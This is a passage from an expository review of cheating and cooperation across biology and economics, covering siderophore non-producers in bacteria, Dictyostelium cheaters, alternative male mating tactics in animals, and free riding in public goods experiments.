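The four winners pass at least two of the three tests that Leeks and colleagues use to identify a cheat. The four losers took up the pyoverdine but didn't increase relative to the strain that made it, perhaps because their receptors fitted it poorly or because the producer poisoned them. If these eight strains are typical, perhaps half of the 8.9% can cheat a given compatible neighbour. But the count leaves out partial cheats, such as a strain that makes 30% of the usual amount and might exploit one that makes 100%.

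Four of the eight non-producers had lost large parts of the gene cluster for making pyoverdine. The other four still had the whole cluster but made only 1.4% to 3.1% of the reference amount of pyoverdine. Butaitė and colleagues suggest that strains like these may live on their own small supply when alone and exploit others when they can, much as normal yeast does with invertase.

A survey based only on genes would classify those four as producers. *Siderophore synthetase-receptor gene coevolution reveals habitat- and pathogen-specific bacterial iron interaction networks* reports that 264 of its 1,928 *Pseudomonas* genomes, or 13.7%, lacked the genes for making pyoverdine but had at least one receptor for it. Another 678 strains could make pyoverdine and had more than one receptor, so many producers may be able to exploit each other. The genomes came from people, soil, plants, water and, in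 many cases, unknown sources, so 13.7% isn't the share of such strains in any particular place.

The count for *P. aeruginosa* alone is much lower. Morgan and colleagues cite a survey that found eight siderophore cheats among 345 natural isolates, or 2.3%, and conclude that cooperation is the norm in wild microbes. That survey, *Distribution and evolution of ferripyoverdine receptors in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (2009), combined strains from the environment and from patients and sorted them by their pyoverdine receptors. Like the genome survey, it doesn't describe a single population whose members compete with each other.

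### *Vibrio* in seawater

*Public good dynamics drive evolution of iron acquisition strategies* (Cordero, Ventouras and colleagues, 2012) found many more non-producers among marine bacteria of the *Vibrio* family. Even among close relatives, only some strains could make siderophores. Butaitė and colleagues put the overall share of non-producers at 60%.

The non-producers had lost the genes for making siderophores but kept the genes for taking them up. They grew poorly when iron was scarce, and adding siderophores helped them. If siderophores had become useless in the sea, the uptake genes should have decayed too. These findings are good evidence that non-producers live on other cells' siderophores, but as Butaitė and colleagues point out, they don't include a competition in which a non-producer outgrows a producer.

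Non-producers were more common among bacteria that live on larger particles in the water. In *Microbial Munificence* (2012), Cordero calls these crowded particles "hotspots of social interactions". Unlike a free-floating cell, a cell on a large particle can often rely on having a producer nearby. The pattern also fits the models in which larger groups contain a larger share of cheaters, though large and small particles may differ in other ways that affect the need for siderophores.

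Non-producers made up 60% of the *Vibrio* strains but only 9% of the *Pseudomonas*. One possible reason is that each of the *Vibrio* siderophores comes in a single form, so a cell with the right receptor can use the siderophore of any strain that makes it. The 16 *Pseudomonas* producers that Butaitė and colleagues sequenced made 11 different pyoverdines, so a non-producer needs a receptor that fits whatever its neighbours make. In soil, low producers tended to benefit most from the pyoverdine of close relatives, which would fit the receptors they had inherited. In ponds, where strains mix more, low producers often benefited from the pyoverdine of distant relatives and may have acquired the receptors for it from other bacteria.

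### *P. aeruginosa* in the lungs of patients

Hospitals repeatedly sample the bacteria of people with cystic fibrosis, so researchers can follow the same lineages for years. Sandra Andersen and colleagues did this with patients in Denmark and reported in 2015 that *P. aeruginosa* often stopped making pyoverdine during an infection but kept the receptor for it while producers were still present. Non-producers appeared in 12 of 35 young patients, on average about three years after the infection began.

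Non-producers often appeared after cooperation had increased. *Privatisation rescues function following loss of cooperation* reports that in 25 of 45 lineages, some bacteria came to make over 30% more pyoverdine than the first ones sampled. Non-producers later appeared in eight of 24 lineages with these heavy producers and in four of 21 without them. Theory predicts this, because a cheater saves more relative to its neighbours when they make more pyoverdine. The numbers are small, but the difference was statistically significant after the team accounted for when it had sampled each lineage.

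Across the young patients and a second group with older infections, cheaters appeared 14 times without replacing the producers during the sampling period. In eight other cases, producers disappeared from the samples. Some lineages kept making pyoverdine for more than 30 years.

Some of the apparent takeovers may have been mixtures, since each sample supplied only one to eight colonies. If producers made up 10% of the bacteria, a sample of eight colonies would contain no producers 43% of the time. Repeated samples make it less likely that a mixture is mistaken for a takeover.

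Lungs deteriorate during an infection, which changes the forms of iron available, so bacteria might stop making pyoverdine for reasons unrelated to cheating. Andersen and colleagues tested this by checking when the bacteria increased their use of a private system for taking iron from haem. If changes in the lung were the cause, this increase should come late in an infection whether or not pyoverdine producers remained. Instead, the mutations responsible appeared 15 times where pyoverdine production had already stopped and only once where it continued, even though some lineages kept making pyoverdine for decades. This makes cheating the better explanation for most of the losses.

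West and Griffin think cheaters spread in the lung because relatedness there is fairly low.

### Why wild *D. discoideum* lacks obligate cheaters

Obligate cheaters of *D. discoideum*, which can't build fruiting bodies alone, evolve readily in the laboratory when experimenters keep relatedness low. But Medina, Larsen and colleagues (2024) report in *In the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum, shortened stalks may limit obligate cheater* that extensive sampling of natural fruiting bodies has found none.

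The main explanation is that relatedness in natural fruiting bodies is high. When an obligate cheater multiplies, its descendants mostly gather with each other, with no cooperators to build the stalk. The *fbxA* mutant, for example, gets more than its share of the spores when mixed with other strains but produces few on its own.

The possible gain from cheating is too small to make up for this. A normal strain loses about 20% of its cells to the stalk, so a cheater that turns every cell into a spore produces only 1.25 times as many spores from the same number of cells. If it produces none when alone, it must share fruiting bodies with cooperators at least 80% of the time to produce as many spores as they do.

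Medina and colleagues found that cheaters have another disadvantage even when they find partners, because they shorten the stalks of the fruiting bodies. The researchers mixed a wild strain with EC2, an obligate cheater that had evolved from it in the laboratory, in seven proportions from no cheaters to all cheaters, and measured the stalks. Stalks were about 1.6 millimetres tall without cheaters, and each additional 10 percentage points of cheaters shortened them by about 0.13 millimetres. By that estimate, a half-and-half mixture has a stalk of about 0.9 millimetres.

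The steady decline also suggests that EC2 simply keeps its own cells out of the stalk and that the wild strain doesn't compensate. If EC2 forced its partners to supply the missing stalk cells, stalks should have stayed at full length until cheaters made up about 80% of the mixture.

Tall stalks probably help passing insects pick up spores. In an earlier experiment, fruit flies were less likely to carry spores from flattened fruiting bodies, but Medina and colleagues didn't measure how well spores disperse from short ones. A short stalk harms every spore on it, including the cooperators', so it can't remove a cheater's advantage over its partners in the same fruiting body. It puts cheaters at a disadvantage only if their fruiting bodies compete with taller ones that contain fewer cheaters. In the experiment that produced EC2, researchers moved the spores by hand, so short stalks did no harm.

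Searches that collect fruiting bodies miss obligate cheaters without partners, because these don't form fruiting bodies. Milder cheating may well be common. Wild strains differ in how many cells they put into the stalk, so one strain can exploit another and still fruit normally by itself.

A strain that does well in mixtures isn't necessarily cheating, though. In *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010) took mixtures of eight wild strains through ten rounds of growth and fruiting. The same three strains became the most common in all 12 populations with low relatedness. None of these winners took more than its share of the spores when mixed with the five losers. Each made more spores than the losers when grown alone, fruited sooner, or both. Two of the winners did cheat the third, but it persisted.

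### Balance, repeated mutation or change

| Population | Sample | Non-producers or obligate cheaters | Evidence of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pseudomonas*, soil and ponds in Zurich | 315 isolates | 8.9% | Four of eight beat a compatible producer |
| *Pseudomonas*, genome collection | 1,928 genomes | 13.7% | Receptor kept |
| *P. aeruginosa*, environment and patients | 345 isolates | 2.3% | No contests reported with the count |
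| *Vibrio* family, seawater | Groups of close relatives | About 60% | Uptake genes kept; siderophores aid growth |
| *P. aeruginosa*, lungs of young patients | 35 patients | Appeared in 12 patients | Receptor kept while producers remained |
| *D. discoideum*, natural fruiting bodies | Extensive sampling | None found | Laboratory-evolved strains cheat |

Only the Zurich study put wild non-producers in direct competition with producers from the same place. Dependence on neighbours is cheating only if it harms the producers, and a strain that keeps a receptor may depend on its neighbours without harming them. Morris, Lenski and Zinser (2012), in *The Black Queen Hypothesis*, argue that selection has favoured gene loss in *Prochlorococcus*, one of the most numerous bacteria in the open ocean, and that such losses can leave microbes dependent on others around them.

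Repeated mutation can explain very low shares of cheaters but probably not higher ones. If one cooperator in a million mutates into a cheater each generation, mutation alone could keep cheaters at 8.9% only if their disadvantage were about 0.001%. The true rate may be higher because a mutation in any of several genes can stop pyoverdine production, but even a tenfold increase would allow a disadvantage of only 0.01%. In Zurich, non-producers were scattered across the *Pseudomonas* family tree, so they keep arising from producers. Something else must then let them spread or persist, such as an advantage while rare, or patches with enough iron that siderophores don't matter. Repeated mutation is a better explanation for obligate cheaters in *D. discoideum*, where new ones probably appear and die out before anyone samples them.

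It is harder to judge whether any of these shares is stable. In Zurich, the 28 non-producers (8.9% of 315 isolates) came from 14 of the 16 communities. If non-producers made up 8.9% of every community, a random sample of 20 colonies would include none about 15% of the time, so two or three of the 16 communities should appear to have none, and two did. If non-producers were instead taking over, with communities at different stages, some communities would more likely have had high counts and many others none. This hints at a common low level, but communities on one campus may exchange strains, and the team sampled them only once.

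The lung studies did follow populations over time, and the mix of cheaters and cooperators often changed. Both types were still present in 14 cases, but that doesn't establish a balance, because a few colonies per sample are too few to show whether the cheaters' share held steady.

The communities Butaitė and colleagues studied contained both cheaters and producers that those cheaters couldn't exploit. Laboratory strains with these traits have coexisted in a rock-paper-scissors cycle, and wild strains might do the same. Kümmerli warns that it is often hard to tell what selection pressures produced a trait found in nature. Repeated counts in the same soil or pond could at least show whether the proportions of these types cycle, stay steady or shift slowly as one type takes over.

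## Alternative mating tactics in animals

Cheating is easier to follow in animals than in soil bacteria, because researchers can mark individuals, watch them for life and use DNA to identify fathers. In many species, some males defend territories, build nests or court females, while others exploit that work to get matings. Biologists call these alternative reproductive tactics. By 2011 they had been reported in over 100 species, but Schradin and Lindholm (2011) noted that their effect on reproduction had been measured in only a few.

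### Two ways for sneakers to persist

A male that sneaks matings avoids fighting and courtship, but it needs other males to attract females. As sneakers become common, they compete with each other for a shrinking number of territories to exploit, so each sneaker should father fewer offspring.

If genes fix each male's tactic for life, both tactics can persist only if their average success is equal in the long run. But if all males inherit the same rule for choosing a tactic, such as "fight if large, sneak if small", the tactics can stay unequal in success, because a small male that sneaks may leave fewer offspring than a large male that fights but still more than it would leave by fighting.

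In *Alternative reproductive strategies and tactics*, Gross (1996) concluded that almost all known cases of alternative mating tactics were conditional, meaning that a male's tactic depends on his state or surroundings. Gross found only a few candidates for genetically fixed types and no documented case of a mixed strategy, in which an animal chooses between tactics at random with fixed probabilities. Mixed strategies may therefore be rare in mating.

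### The switch point

Gross explained conditional tactics with a switch point, the status at which both tactics bring the same success. Suppose the males of a fish species are between 10 and 20 centimetres long, and every length is equally common. A male of length s that fights leaves 2(s − 10) offspring, so the smallest males gain nothing by fighting and the largest leave 20 offspring. A sneaker leaves 6, whatever its length. The tactics are equally good when

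2(s − 10) = 6,

which gives a switch point of 13 centimetres. The 30% of males that are shorter do better by sneaking, and the rest do better by fighting. Fighters then leave 13 offspring on average, more than twice as many as sneakers, but no sneaker would gain by changing tactic. An 11-centimetre male that fought would leave 2 offspring instead of 6.

Selection keeps the switch point at 13 centimetres. If a mutation raised it to 15, carriers between 13 and 15 centimetres long would sneak and leave 6 offspring, instead of the 8 they could have left on average by fighting.

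Sneakers may also reduce each other's success. Suppose each leaves 9 − 10p offspring, where p is the share of males that sneak. When 30% sneak, each sneaker still leaves 6 offspring, so the switch point stays at 13 centimetres, but now the share returns to 30% if it changes. If half the males sneaked, each sneaker would leave 4 offspring, and every male longer than 12 centimetres would do better by fighting. If only 10% sneaked, each would leave 8, and males of up to 14 centimetres would do better by sneaking. The share of sneakers is stable even though fighters leave more offspring on average.

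A male's better tactic depends on its size relative to its rivals. In Gross's example, a 10-centimetre male sneaks when its rival is 15 centimetres long and fights when its rival is 5. Danger can also change which tactic is better. Male guppies that see a model of a predator court less and sneak more, presumably because courtship makes them easier to catch.

Removing every sneaker would not end sneaking, because the remaining males carry the same conditional rule. Removing mutants would not end free riding in yeast either.

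### Beetles, salmon and mites

In dung beetles of the genus *Onthophagus*, large male larvae become adults with long horns, which they use to fight for females. Smaller male larvae become adults with tiny horns or none, and these try to sneak matings. Researchers can change which form develops by changing what the larvae eat.

In some species, the males that sneak may be the stronger ones. Male coho salmon either mature early as jacks, which sneak onto the spawning grounds, or mature later as hooknoses, which fight. The fastest-growing juveniles become jacks. Because these juveniles probably have the highest status, Gross argued that jacks may be more successful on average than hooknoses. Some animals both cooperate and cheat. The oldest female goldeneye ducks keep their own nests and also lay eggs in the nests of younger females. The male blue tits that females prefer have partners and also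 father chicks in other nests.

Genes can shift the threshold that determines which conditional tactic an animal adopts. Male bulb mites become either fighters, with thick, sharp legs that can kill rivals, or scramblers, which lack these weapons. Well-fed juveniles grow larger and more often become fighters. *The role of genetic diversity in the evolution and maintenance* (Stewart, Draaijer and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which selection against fighters shifted the threshold as theory predicted. The threshold also evolved under selection against scramblers, but the theory didn't account for that change. Stewart and colleagues suspect that the mites were responding to changes the treatment caused in the population.

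Estimates of how much of the variation in tactic comes from genetic differences range from 18% to more than 100%, which is impossible, so at least some of them must be poor. The selection experiment is better evidence, because the threshold could not have evolved without genetic variation in it. The share of sneakers can therefore change over generations even if no male is born a sneaker.

### Three kinds of male ruff

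The ruff is a wading bird whose males display to females on shared grounds called leks. There are three types of male. Independents, which make up 80–95% of males, are large, often have dark ornamental feathers and defend small courts. Satellites make up 5–20%, usually have white ornamental feathers and join independents on their courts instead of defending their own. Faeders make up less than 1%, are small and look like females. When a female invites a displaying male to mate, faeders try to mate with her quickly.

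A ruff's form depends on a stretch of one chromosome that contains about 100 genes. Independents have two normal copies. Satellites and faeders have one normal copy and one inverted copy, which comes in a satellite version and a faeder version. The inversion breaks a gene that cells need to divide, and birds with two inverted copies die before hatching or soon after. In one captive flock, pairs in which both birds carried the satellite version produced 38 surviving offspring. None had two inverted copies, though nine or ten would be expected if such birds survived as well as the others.

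These deaths can hold the inversion at a steady share. While carriers are rare, they seldom mate with each other and lose few offspring. As they spread, they meet more often and lose more. If carriers have a reproductive advantage s over other birds, the inverted copies settle at a fraction

s/(1 + 2s)

of all copies. An advantage of 5.6% gives 5%, which means that about one bird in ten is a carrier. The carriers' advantage doesn't have to shrink through competition between males for this balance to exist.

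The advantage probably has to come from males. In *Intralocus conflicts associated with a supergene*, Giraldo-Deck, Loveland and colleagues (2022) followed 186 captive female ruffs for three years. In the time an independent female would take to lay 100 eggs, she would raise about 25 chicks to flying age, a satellite female about 16 and a faeder female about 3. The faeder figure is uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 16, but faeder females clearly did worse than independents.

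The team then calculated how many eggs each kind of male would have to fertilise for the shares to stay constant. Compared with an average male, an independent would need to fertilise 0.94 times as many, a satellite 1.20 times and a faeder 2.94 times. Counts from the wild fit the assumption of stable shares, but the team didn't measure how many eggs the males fertilised. Longer life alone is unlikely to explain the stable shares, because faeder males would have to live about three times as long as independents, and faeder females about eight times as long.

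In the ruff, both sexes can carry the inversion, so faeder males can do much better than other males without replacing them, as long as faeder females do much worse than other females. The rule of equal success therefore applies to each version of the chromosome across males and females together, not to males alone.

Satellites need above-average success, yet researchers have seen them mate only rarely on leks. Widemo (1998) suggested that they may live or breed for longer and also mate away from leks and during migration. Satellites and faeders have larger testes than independents, which may help them fertilise more eggs when a female mates with several males.

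It is unclear how long the three forms have coexisted. The normal and inverted copies differ as much as they would after about 4 million years of separation. But in *Low Mutation Load in a Supergene Underpinning Alternative Male Mating Strategies*, Hill, Enbody and colleagues found fewer harmful mutations on the inverted copies than they expected after that long. They suggest that the inversion is much younger, or that ruffs acquired it by interbreeding with a lineage that has since died out. They date the satellite version to only about 70,000 years ago, compared with an earlier estimate of about 500,000.

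### Isopods, lizards and fig wasps

The marine isopod *Paracerceis sculpta*, a small crustacean, breeds inside sponges. Large males fight over females and defend harems, medium-sized males mimic females, and small males sneak into the harems. In 1991 Stephen Shuster and Michael Wade concluded that three versions of one gene produce these forms and that the three forms have equal mating success.

Gross was not convinced, because Shuster and Wade had not measured paternity for every combination of males and had left out differences in how fast males mature and how many die while dispersing. A form that matures sooner has less time to die before it breeds, so forms with equal mating success as adults could still have unequal success over a lifetime. No one had tested whether each form did better when rare, either. Cook (2021), in *Sexual selection on population-level mating opportunities drives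 morph ratios*, nevertheless counts this isopod among the best-supported cases of equal success.

When a population has three mating types, their shares can cycle instead of settling at fixed values. In 1996 Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively described a rock-paper-scissors cycle in side-blotched lizards. Orange-throated males hold large territories and take females from the less aggressive blue-throated males. Yellow-throated males hold no territory and look like females, so they can sneak matings on the orange-throated males' large territories. Blue-throated males guard their mates more closely and keep the yellow-throated males out. Each type could invade when the type it beats was common. Over six years of counts, the shares rose and fell in the predicted order, but six years is too short to tell whether the swings are growing or shrinking.

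Alonzo and Calsbeek (2010) studied when mating tactics can coexist. They assumed that males defending more mates or resources defend them less well, which leaves more openings for sneakers. Orange-throated males illustrate this trade-off.

Cook tested more precisely whether two mating tactics are equally successful in *Pseudidarnes minerva*, a wasp that develops inside figs. Wingless males mate with females in the fig where they grew up. Winged males leave and mate with females that left their own figs unmated. The wasp provides an unusually clear test of the theory, although it isn't an example of cheating because neither type of male exploits the other's work.

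The biologist W. D. Hamilton predicted that the share of males with wings would equal the share of females that leave unmated. If 84% of females leave unmated but only 60% of males have wings, winged males have 84/60, or 1.4, times the average number of mating opportunities. Wingless males have 16/40, or 0.4, times the average, so winged males should spread.

Cook collected 243 wasps from 114 figs around Sydney. Of the males, 67 of 80 (84%) had wings, and an estimated 137 of 163 females (also 84%) left their figs unmated. Correcting for wingless males that Cook had probably missed lowered the winged share to 79%, which still didn't differ significantly from the share of unmated females. Cook inferred which females had mated from whether their figs contained wingless males. An earlier sample matched much less closely, with 77% of males winged and 42% of females unmated, but it came from a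 study with a different purpose and more limited sampling. The newer result is good evidence that mating opportunities set the balance between winged and wingless males in this species, though Cook didn't measure the males' lifetime success.

### Measuring lifetime success

*A meta-analysis on alternative mating tactics* (Da Silva, De Almeida and colleagues, 2024) combined studies of many species to test whether territorial males do better than sneakers. Males using the main tactic, usually the more aggressive one, had higher mating success in species whose males can switch tactics, but the two tactics had similar success in species whose males can't.

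This pattern fits the theory, but most of the data covered short periods. Suppose a territorial male gets two matings a week for three weeks, while a sneaker gets one a week for six weeks. Each gets six in its life, but the territorial male would look twice as successful in a one-week study. Conversely, if both get the same number of matings per week but one lives twice as long, they would wrongly appear equally successful in a short study.

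Age at maturity also matters. Bluegill sneakers mature at age two and nest builders at seven. If half the fish died each year, only one in 32 of those alive at two would reach seven. A nest builder that survived would need 32 times the reproductive success of a sneaker to make up for the risk of waiting.

A third problem is that many males never mate. Darmis, Vezyrakis and Guenther (2025) note in *Male reproductive tactics in house mice* that most studies leave these males out, whereas theirs followed 244 male mice throughout life. Leaving them out can bias the comparison greatly. Suppose 20 of 100 territorial males get ten matings each, 80 of 100 sneakers average 2.5, and the rest of both types get none. Both types then average two matings per male, but a researcher who counted only the males that mated would report ten for territorial males and 2.5 for sneakers.

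Counting matings can also be a poor measure of male success when several males fertilise the same eggs. In horseshoe crabs, one male pairs with the female and others, called satellites, gather around the pair. DNA tests showed that satellites fertilise about 40% of a female's eggs, which a count of pairs would leave out.

Finally, a study can fail to find a difference in success even when one exists. Researchers calculated equal success for the three genetically different sizes of male swordtail fish, but their margins of error were so wide that they doubted the result. Gross argued that a claim of equal success is questionable unless researchers also show that a type does worse when it becomes common. In 1996 he knew of only two field studies of this frequency dependence, in goldeneye ducks and bluegill sunfish.

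### Territorial and sneaking damselflies

*Mnais* damselflies, which live along streams in Japan, have two genetically fixed types of male. Orange-winged males usually defend places where females lay eggs, while clear-winged males usually hide nearby and try to intercept the females. Between 40% and 70% of males have orange wings, depending on the time and place, so both types are too common to be explained by repeated mutation.

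Sherratt, Beatty and colleagues (2025), in *Territorial-sneaker games with non-uniform interactions and female mate choice*, adapted the hawk-dove game to these males. They set the value of a successful mating at 1. When a territorial male meets a sneaker near a female, the territorial male fertilises her with probability q, after spending d on display. Two males of the same type fight, and each loses C. Only a fraction m of encounters happen when a female is present, but males of the same type fight even without one. If q is constant, both types persist when C/m exceeds both

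(2q − d − 1)/2 and (1 + 2d − 2q)/2.

Exceeding the first threshold lets sneakers invade a population of territorial males, and exceeding the second lets territorial males invade a population of sneakers. With q = 0.8, d = 0.05 and m = 0.4, the thresholds are 0.275 and −0.25, so both types persist if C exceeds 0.275 × 0.4 = 0.11. If a female were present at every encounter, C would have to exceed 0.275. Fights without a female use energy and bring no mating, which gives an advantage to males that meet few of their own type.

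If all males meet at random and C is 0.15, sneakers settle at about 14% of males. Doubling C to 0.3 raises their share to about 32%, because territorial males lose more by fighting each other. In nature, meetings aren't random, because sneakers seek out occupied territories. In the model with fixed payoffs, unequal meeting rates change the stable share but not the conditions under which each type can spread when rare. They can also add a stable mixture where one type would otherwise always win, but the population reaches it only from some starting shares.

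When females strongly influence who fathers their young, one type of male can replace the other, and which type wins depends on the starting shares of males and of female preferences. The arrival of a related species can also stop the two types from coexisting. Where *M. costalis* and *M. pruinosa* live apart, each has both types of male, but in many places where they live together, *M. costalis* has only orange-winged males and *M. pruinosa* has only clear-winged ones. In the model, females of the rarer species come to prefer whichever type helps them avoid males of the other species, and this preference can eliminate the other type.

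Territorial males might also die younger than sneakers, since they fight more and are easier for predators to see. *Similar Survival Rates of Territorial and Sneaker Males in a Polymorphic Damselfly* (Tsubaki, Hooper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five field datasets collected between 1992 and 2007, covering more than 3,800 marked damselflies. The orange-winged territorial males were easier for researchers to find, so in most years they appeared to survive better when the analysis ignored this difference. After the researchers corrected for it, neither type clearly survived better in any year.

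The study also offers an explanation for earlier evidence that sneakers live longer. Those calculations assumed that all the males emerged on the same day, but in 1992 young clear-winged males first appeared an average of about 2.6 days later than orange-winged males. Treating the two groups as the same age could make the sneakers seem longer-lived.

Because the two types of male survive similarly well in this species, short-term comparisons of their mating success are more reliable. An earlier estimate also found that their lifetime reproductive success was similar. Together with the model, these findings make a fairly strong case for a balance between territorial males and sneakers. A direct test would still have to change the proportions of the two types and check whether the rarer type then reproduced more successfully.

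### Why biologists dispute the division

The distinction between fixed and conditional tactics is not sharp. Male tree lizards come in two colour types that differ in territorial behaviour. Hormones early in life can determine which type a male becomes, though the difference could easily look purely genetic. When researchers castrated males on the day they hatched, all of them grew into one type, and when they gave hatchlings testosterone, almost all grew into the other.

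A tactic that runs in families may still be conditional. Large beetles may have large sons, and large sons grow horns, so fathers and sons will tend to match even if there is no gene for horns. Gross therefore wanted evidence that particular versions of a gene determine the form before anyone claimed that the types were genetically fixed. Breeding experiments have since provided that evidence for the ruff.

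In *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*, Falk, Webster and Rubenstein (2026) make the more basic objection that calling a tactic fixed or conditional describes how an individual comes to use it but doesn't explain why both tactics persist in the population. They would treat the two questions separately. Negative frequency dependence can maintain conditional tactics too, as in the fish example.

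Their objection is sound, but the division still helps predict success. Fixed types must be equally successful to coexist, at least when success is averaged over both sexes, but conditional tactics need not be. Some biologists also argue that fixed types should be rare because a conditional rule can respond to local opportunities and would usually outcompete them. Some other fig wasps do produce more wingless males in figs that contain more wasps. Cook found no sign of this in *P. minerva*, so the argument doesn't hold everywhere.

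In *Spatial structure could explain the maintenance of alternative reproductive tactics*, Sadiq, Bhat and colleagues (2024) simulated how surroundings affect the mating success of male tree crickets (*Oecanthus henryi*). Males may call for females, stay silent, or call through a hole in a leaf, which makes the call louder. On open ground, leaf users got the most matings at every share and density tested, although they gained less as they became common. When the team added bushes, which crickets seldom left, a male usually had no rival on the same bush, so a louder call was of little use. Ordinary callers then got 2–14% more matings than leaf users, and silent males fell less far behind.

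The simulation measured mating success over short periods and left out inheritance, so it shows how bushes could even out the tactics' success but not that the mixture of tactics would last for generations.

### Mimicry and plain sneaking

Most of these sneakers, such as young bluegill cuckolders, exploit other males without deceiving them about what they are, but some mimic females.

| Animal | Gets matings without mimicry | Mimics females |
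|---|---|---|
| Ruff | Satellites | Faeders |
| Isopod *P. sculpta* | Small sneakers | Medium-sized males |
| Side-blotched lizard | – | Yellow-throated males |
| Bluegill sunfish | Younger cuckolders | Older cuckolders |
| *Mnais* damselfly | Clear-winged males | – |
| Dung beetle | Males with tiny or no horns | – |
| Coho salmon | Jacks | – |
| Rove beetle | – | Some smaller males |

Satellite ruffs may not be cheats at all. They compete with independents for matings, but both may gain if displaying together attracts more females.

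Falk and colleagues distinguish mimicry from other alternative tactics because different ratios limit them. A sneaker's success depends on how many males there are to exploit, while a mimic's depends on how common it is relative to whatever it resembles. In some damselfly species, some females look like males, which may help them avoid unwanted matings. If these females became common relative to males, males would benefit from checking apparent males more carefully.

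Some researchers warn that biologists sometimes call an animal a mimic only because it looks like one to people. They cite research on faeder ruffs, males that resemble females, as an example. To show deception, researchers would have to test whether independents, the territorial males, mistake faeders for females.

If independents do mistake faeders for females, detection may not be what keeps faeders rare. With equal numbers of males and females, there are more than 100 real females for every faeder, so an independent that drove away every bird that might be a faeder would probably lose far more matings than it saved. Chicks with two copies of the inversion die, and faeder females breed poorly. These effects could keep the share of faeders low even if independents never learned to tell them from females. To separate these explanations, researchers could add faeders to a lek and see whether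 independents became more suspicious of birds that look like females.

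## Free riders and conditional cooperators in human experiments

Economists study free riding by having small groups play games for money. About half the players usually contribute more when others do, and between a fifth and a third contribute little or nothing. Some researchers think these types are in a stable balance, like the cheaters and cooperators in yeast, but the evidence for that is weak.

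### One round of the game

Four people each receive 20 tokens, which they can later exchange for cash. Each decides privately how many to put into a shared pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so every token in it pays 0.4 tokens to each player. Someone who contributes g tokens earns

20 − g + 0.4 × (total contributions).

If all four players contribute everything, each earns 32 tokens. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the three earn 24 each and the free rider earns 44. A player gets back only 0.4 of each token they contribute, so anyone who cares only about money should contribute nothing. The private road had the same kind of payoffs.

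### Asking people what they would give

A contribution of 10 tokens could come from someone who always gives half or from someone who matches the others and expects them to give 10. To tell such people apart, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (*Are people conditionally cooperative?*, 2001) asked 44 students in Zurich to fill in a table showing how much they would contribute if the other three group members gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. Each student also chose a single contribution without knowing what the others would do.

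A die roll then determined which member of each group would follow the table, while the other three made their single contributions. Suppose those three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6, and the fourth person's table listed a contribution of 5 for that average. The pool then held 23 tokens and each player received 9.2 from it, so the fourth person earned 24.2. The groups played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

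Half of the students (22) were conditional cooperators, whose contributions rose with those of the others. Another 13 (30%) chose to contribute nothing, whatever the others gave. Six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more, and three fitted none of these patterns. Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others exactly. Most gave somewhat less than the others, which makes them partial free riders.

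Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, combined more than 7,000 individual observations from 17 replications and classified them by one set of definitions. Conditional cooperation was again the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, but very few people gave a substantial amount regardless of what others gave. The mix of types may vary between countries. A replication in Russia, listed in FORRT's *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, found a similar share of conditional cooperators but a different distribution of the other types.

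### Why contributions fall

When groups play several rounds, contributions usually start fairly high and then decline. Fischbacher and colleagues suggested that conditional cooperators cause much of the decline by reacting to free riders and to each other.

Suppose three of four players each give the average of what the rest of the group gave in the previous round, and the fourth always gives nothing. If the three start at 12 tokens, the average each sees is 8, so each gives 8 in the second round. Their contributions then fall to 5.3, 3.6 and 2.4 over the next three rounds. Contributions can also decline without a free rider. If all four players start at 12 tokens and then give 80% of the others' average from the previous round, contributions fall to 1.6 by the tenth round.

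In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) tested this explanation with 140 people, who filled in the table and also played ten rounds in groups that changed each round. Based on their tables, 55% were conditional cooperators and 23% were free riders. Before each round, players guessed what the others would give. Contributions fell in all six sessions and were almost always lower than the guesses. In simulations based on these data, contributions fell even when everyone was a conditional cooperator, because people only partly matched what they expected from others.

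Contributions decline because the same people change their behaviour, not because free riders multiply, as they would in a takeover by cheaters. People can also change back, since James Andreoni found in 1988 that contributions recovered when the game restarted.

### Do players misunderstand the game?

*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) argues instead that many players start out thinking that contributing will make them money, and contribute less as they learn that it doesn't. Most experiments can't separate this learning from disappointment with free riders, because after each round players see both what the others gave and what they earned themselves.

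Burton-Chellew and Guérin had 616 people play nine rounds of a public goods game in fixed groups of four. Some groups saw only the others' contributions, some saw only their own earnings, some saw both and some saw neither. A player who understands the rules can work out their earnings from the contributions, so seeing the earnings as well should make no difference. But contributions fell faster among people who saw only their earnings than among those who saw only contributions, by about 1.7 percentage points per round, or about 14 points over the whole game. Seeing what the others gave had little or no effect on the decline.

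Contribution tables may be misleading for the same reason. When people fill one in for a group whose other members are computers, about half still appear to be conditional cooperators, although nobody else benefits from what they give.

Defenders of conditional cooperation point out that people started contributing again when Andreoni restarted the game, which they shouldn't have done if they had learned that contributing loses money. They also note that researchers check players' understanding. Fischbacher and Gächter started the game only after everyone had correctly answered ten questions about the rules. But people who played with computers had also answered such questions, so correct answers don't rule out confusion. A stronger objection to the computer experiments is that players may not have been sure who, if anyone, received the computers' earnings.

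Other experimenters kept human groups and removed the possible motives for conditional cooperation one at a time. In the last version, the numbers in the table were random and unrelated to what anyone gave. People's contributions still rose with these numbers, about two thirds as steeply as in the ordinary version. In a separate test, contributions from people who had shown a strong understanding of the rules rose 45% as steeply as in the ordinary version. Most of the remaining effect came from a dislike of unequal earnings, and very little from a wish to repay kindness.

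Some conditional cooperation is therefore probably real, but less than the tables show. So treating the shares of the types as a long-run balance is risky, because people who contribute by mistake may stop as they gain experience.

### Are the types in a stable balance?

*Experiments investigating cooperative types in humans* (Kurzban and Houser, 2005) makes the most direct argument that human types coexist stably. An earlier working paper, *Conditional Cooperation and Group Dynamics* (Houser and Kurzban, 2003), describes the experiment in detail. The 84 students played in groups of four, and each received 50 tokens per game. A token was worth one cent to a player who kept it, or half a cent to every group member if the player contributed it.

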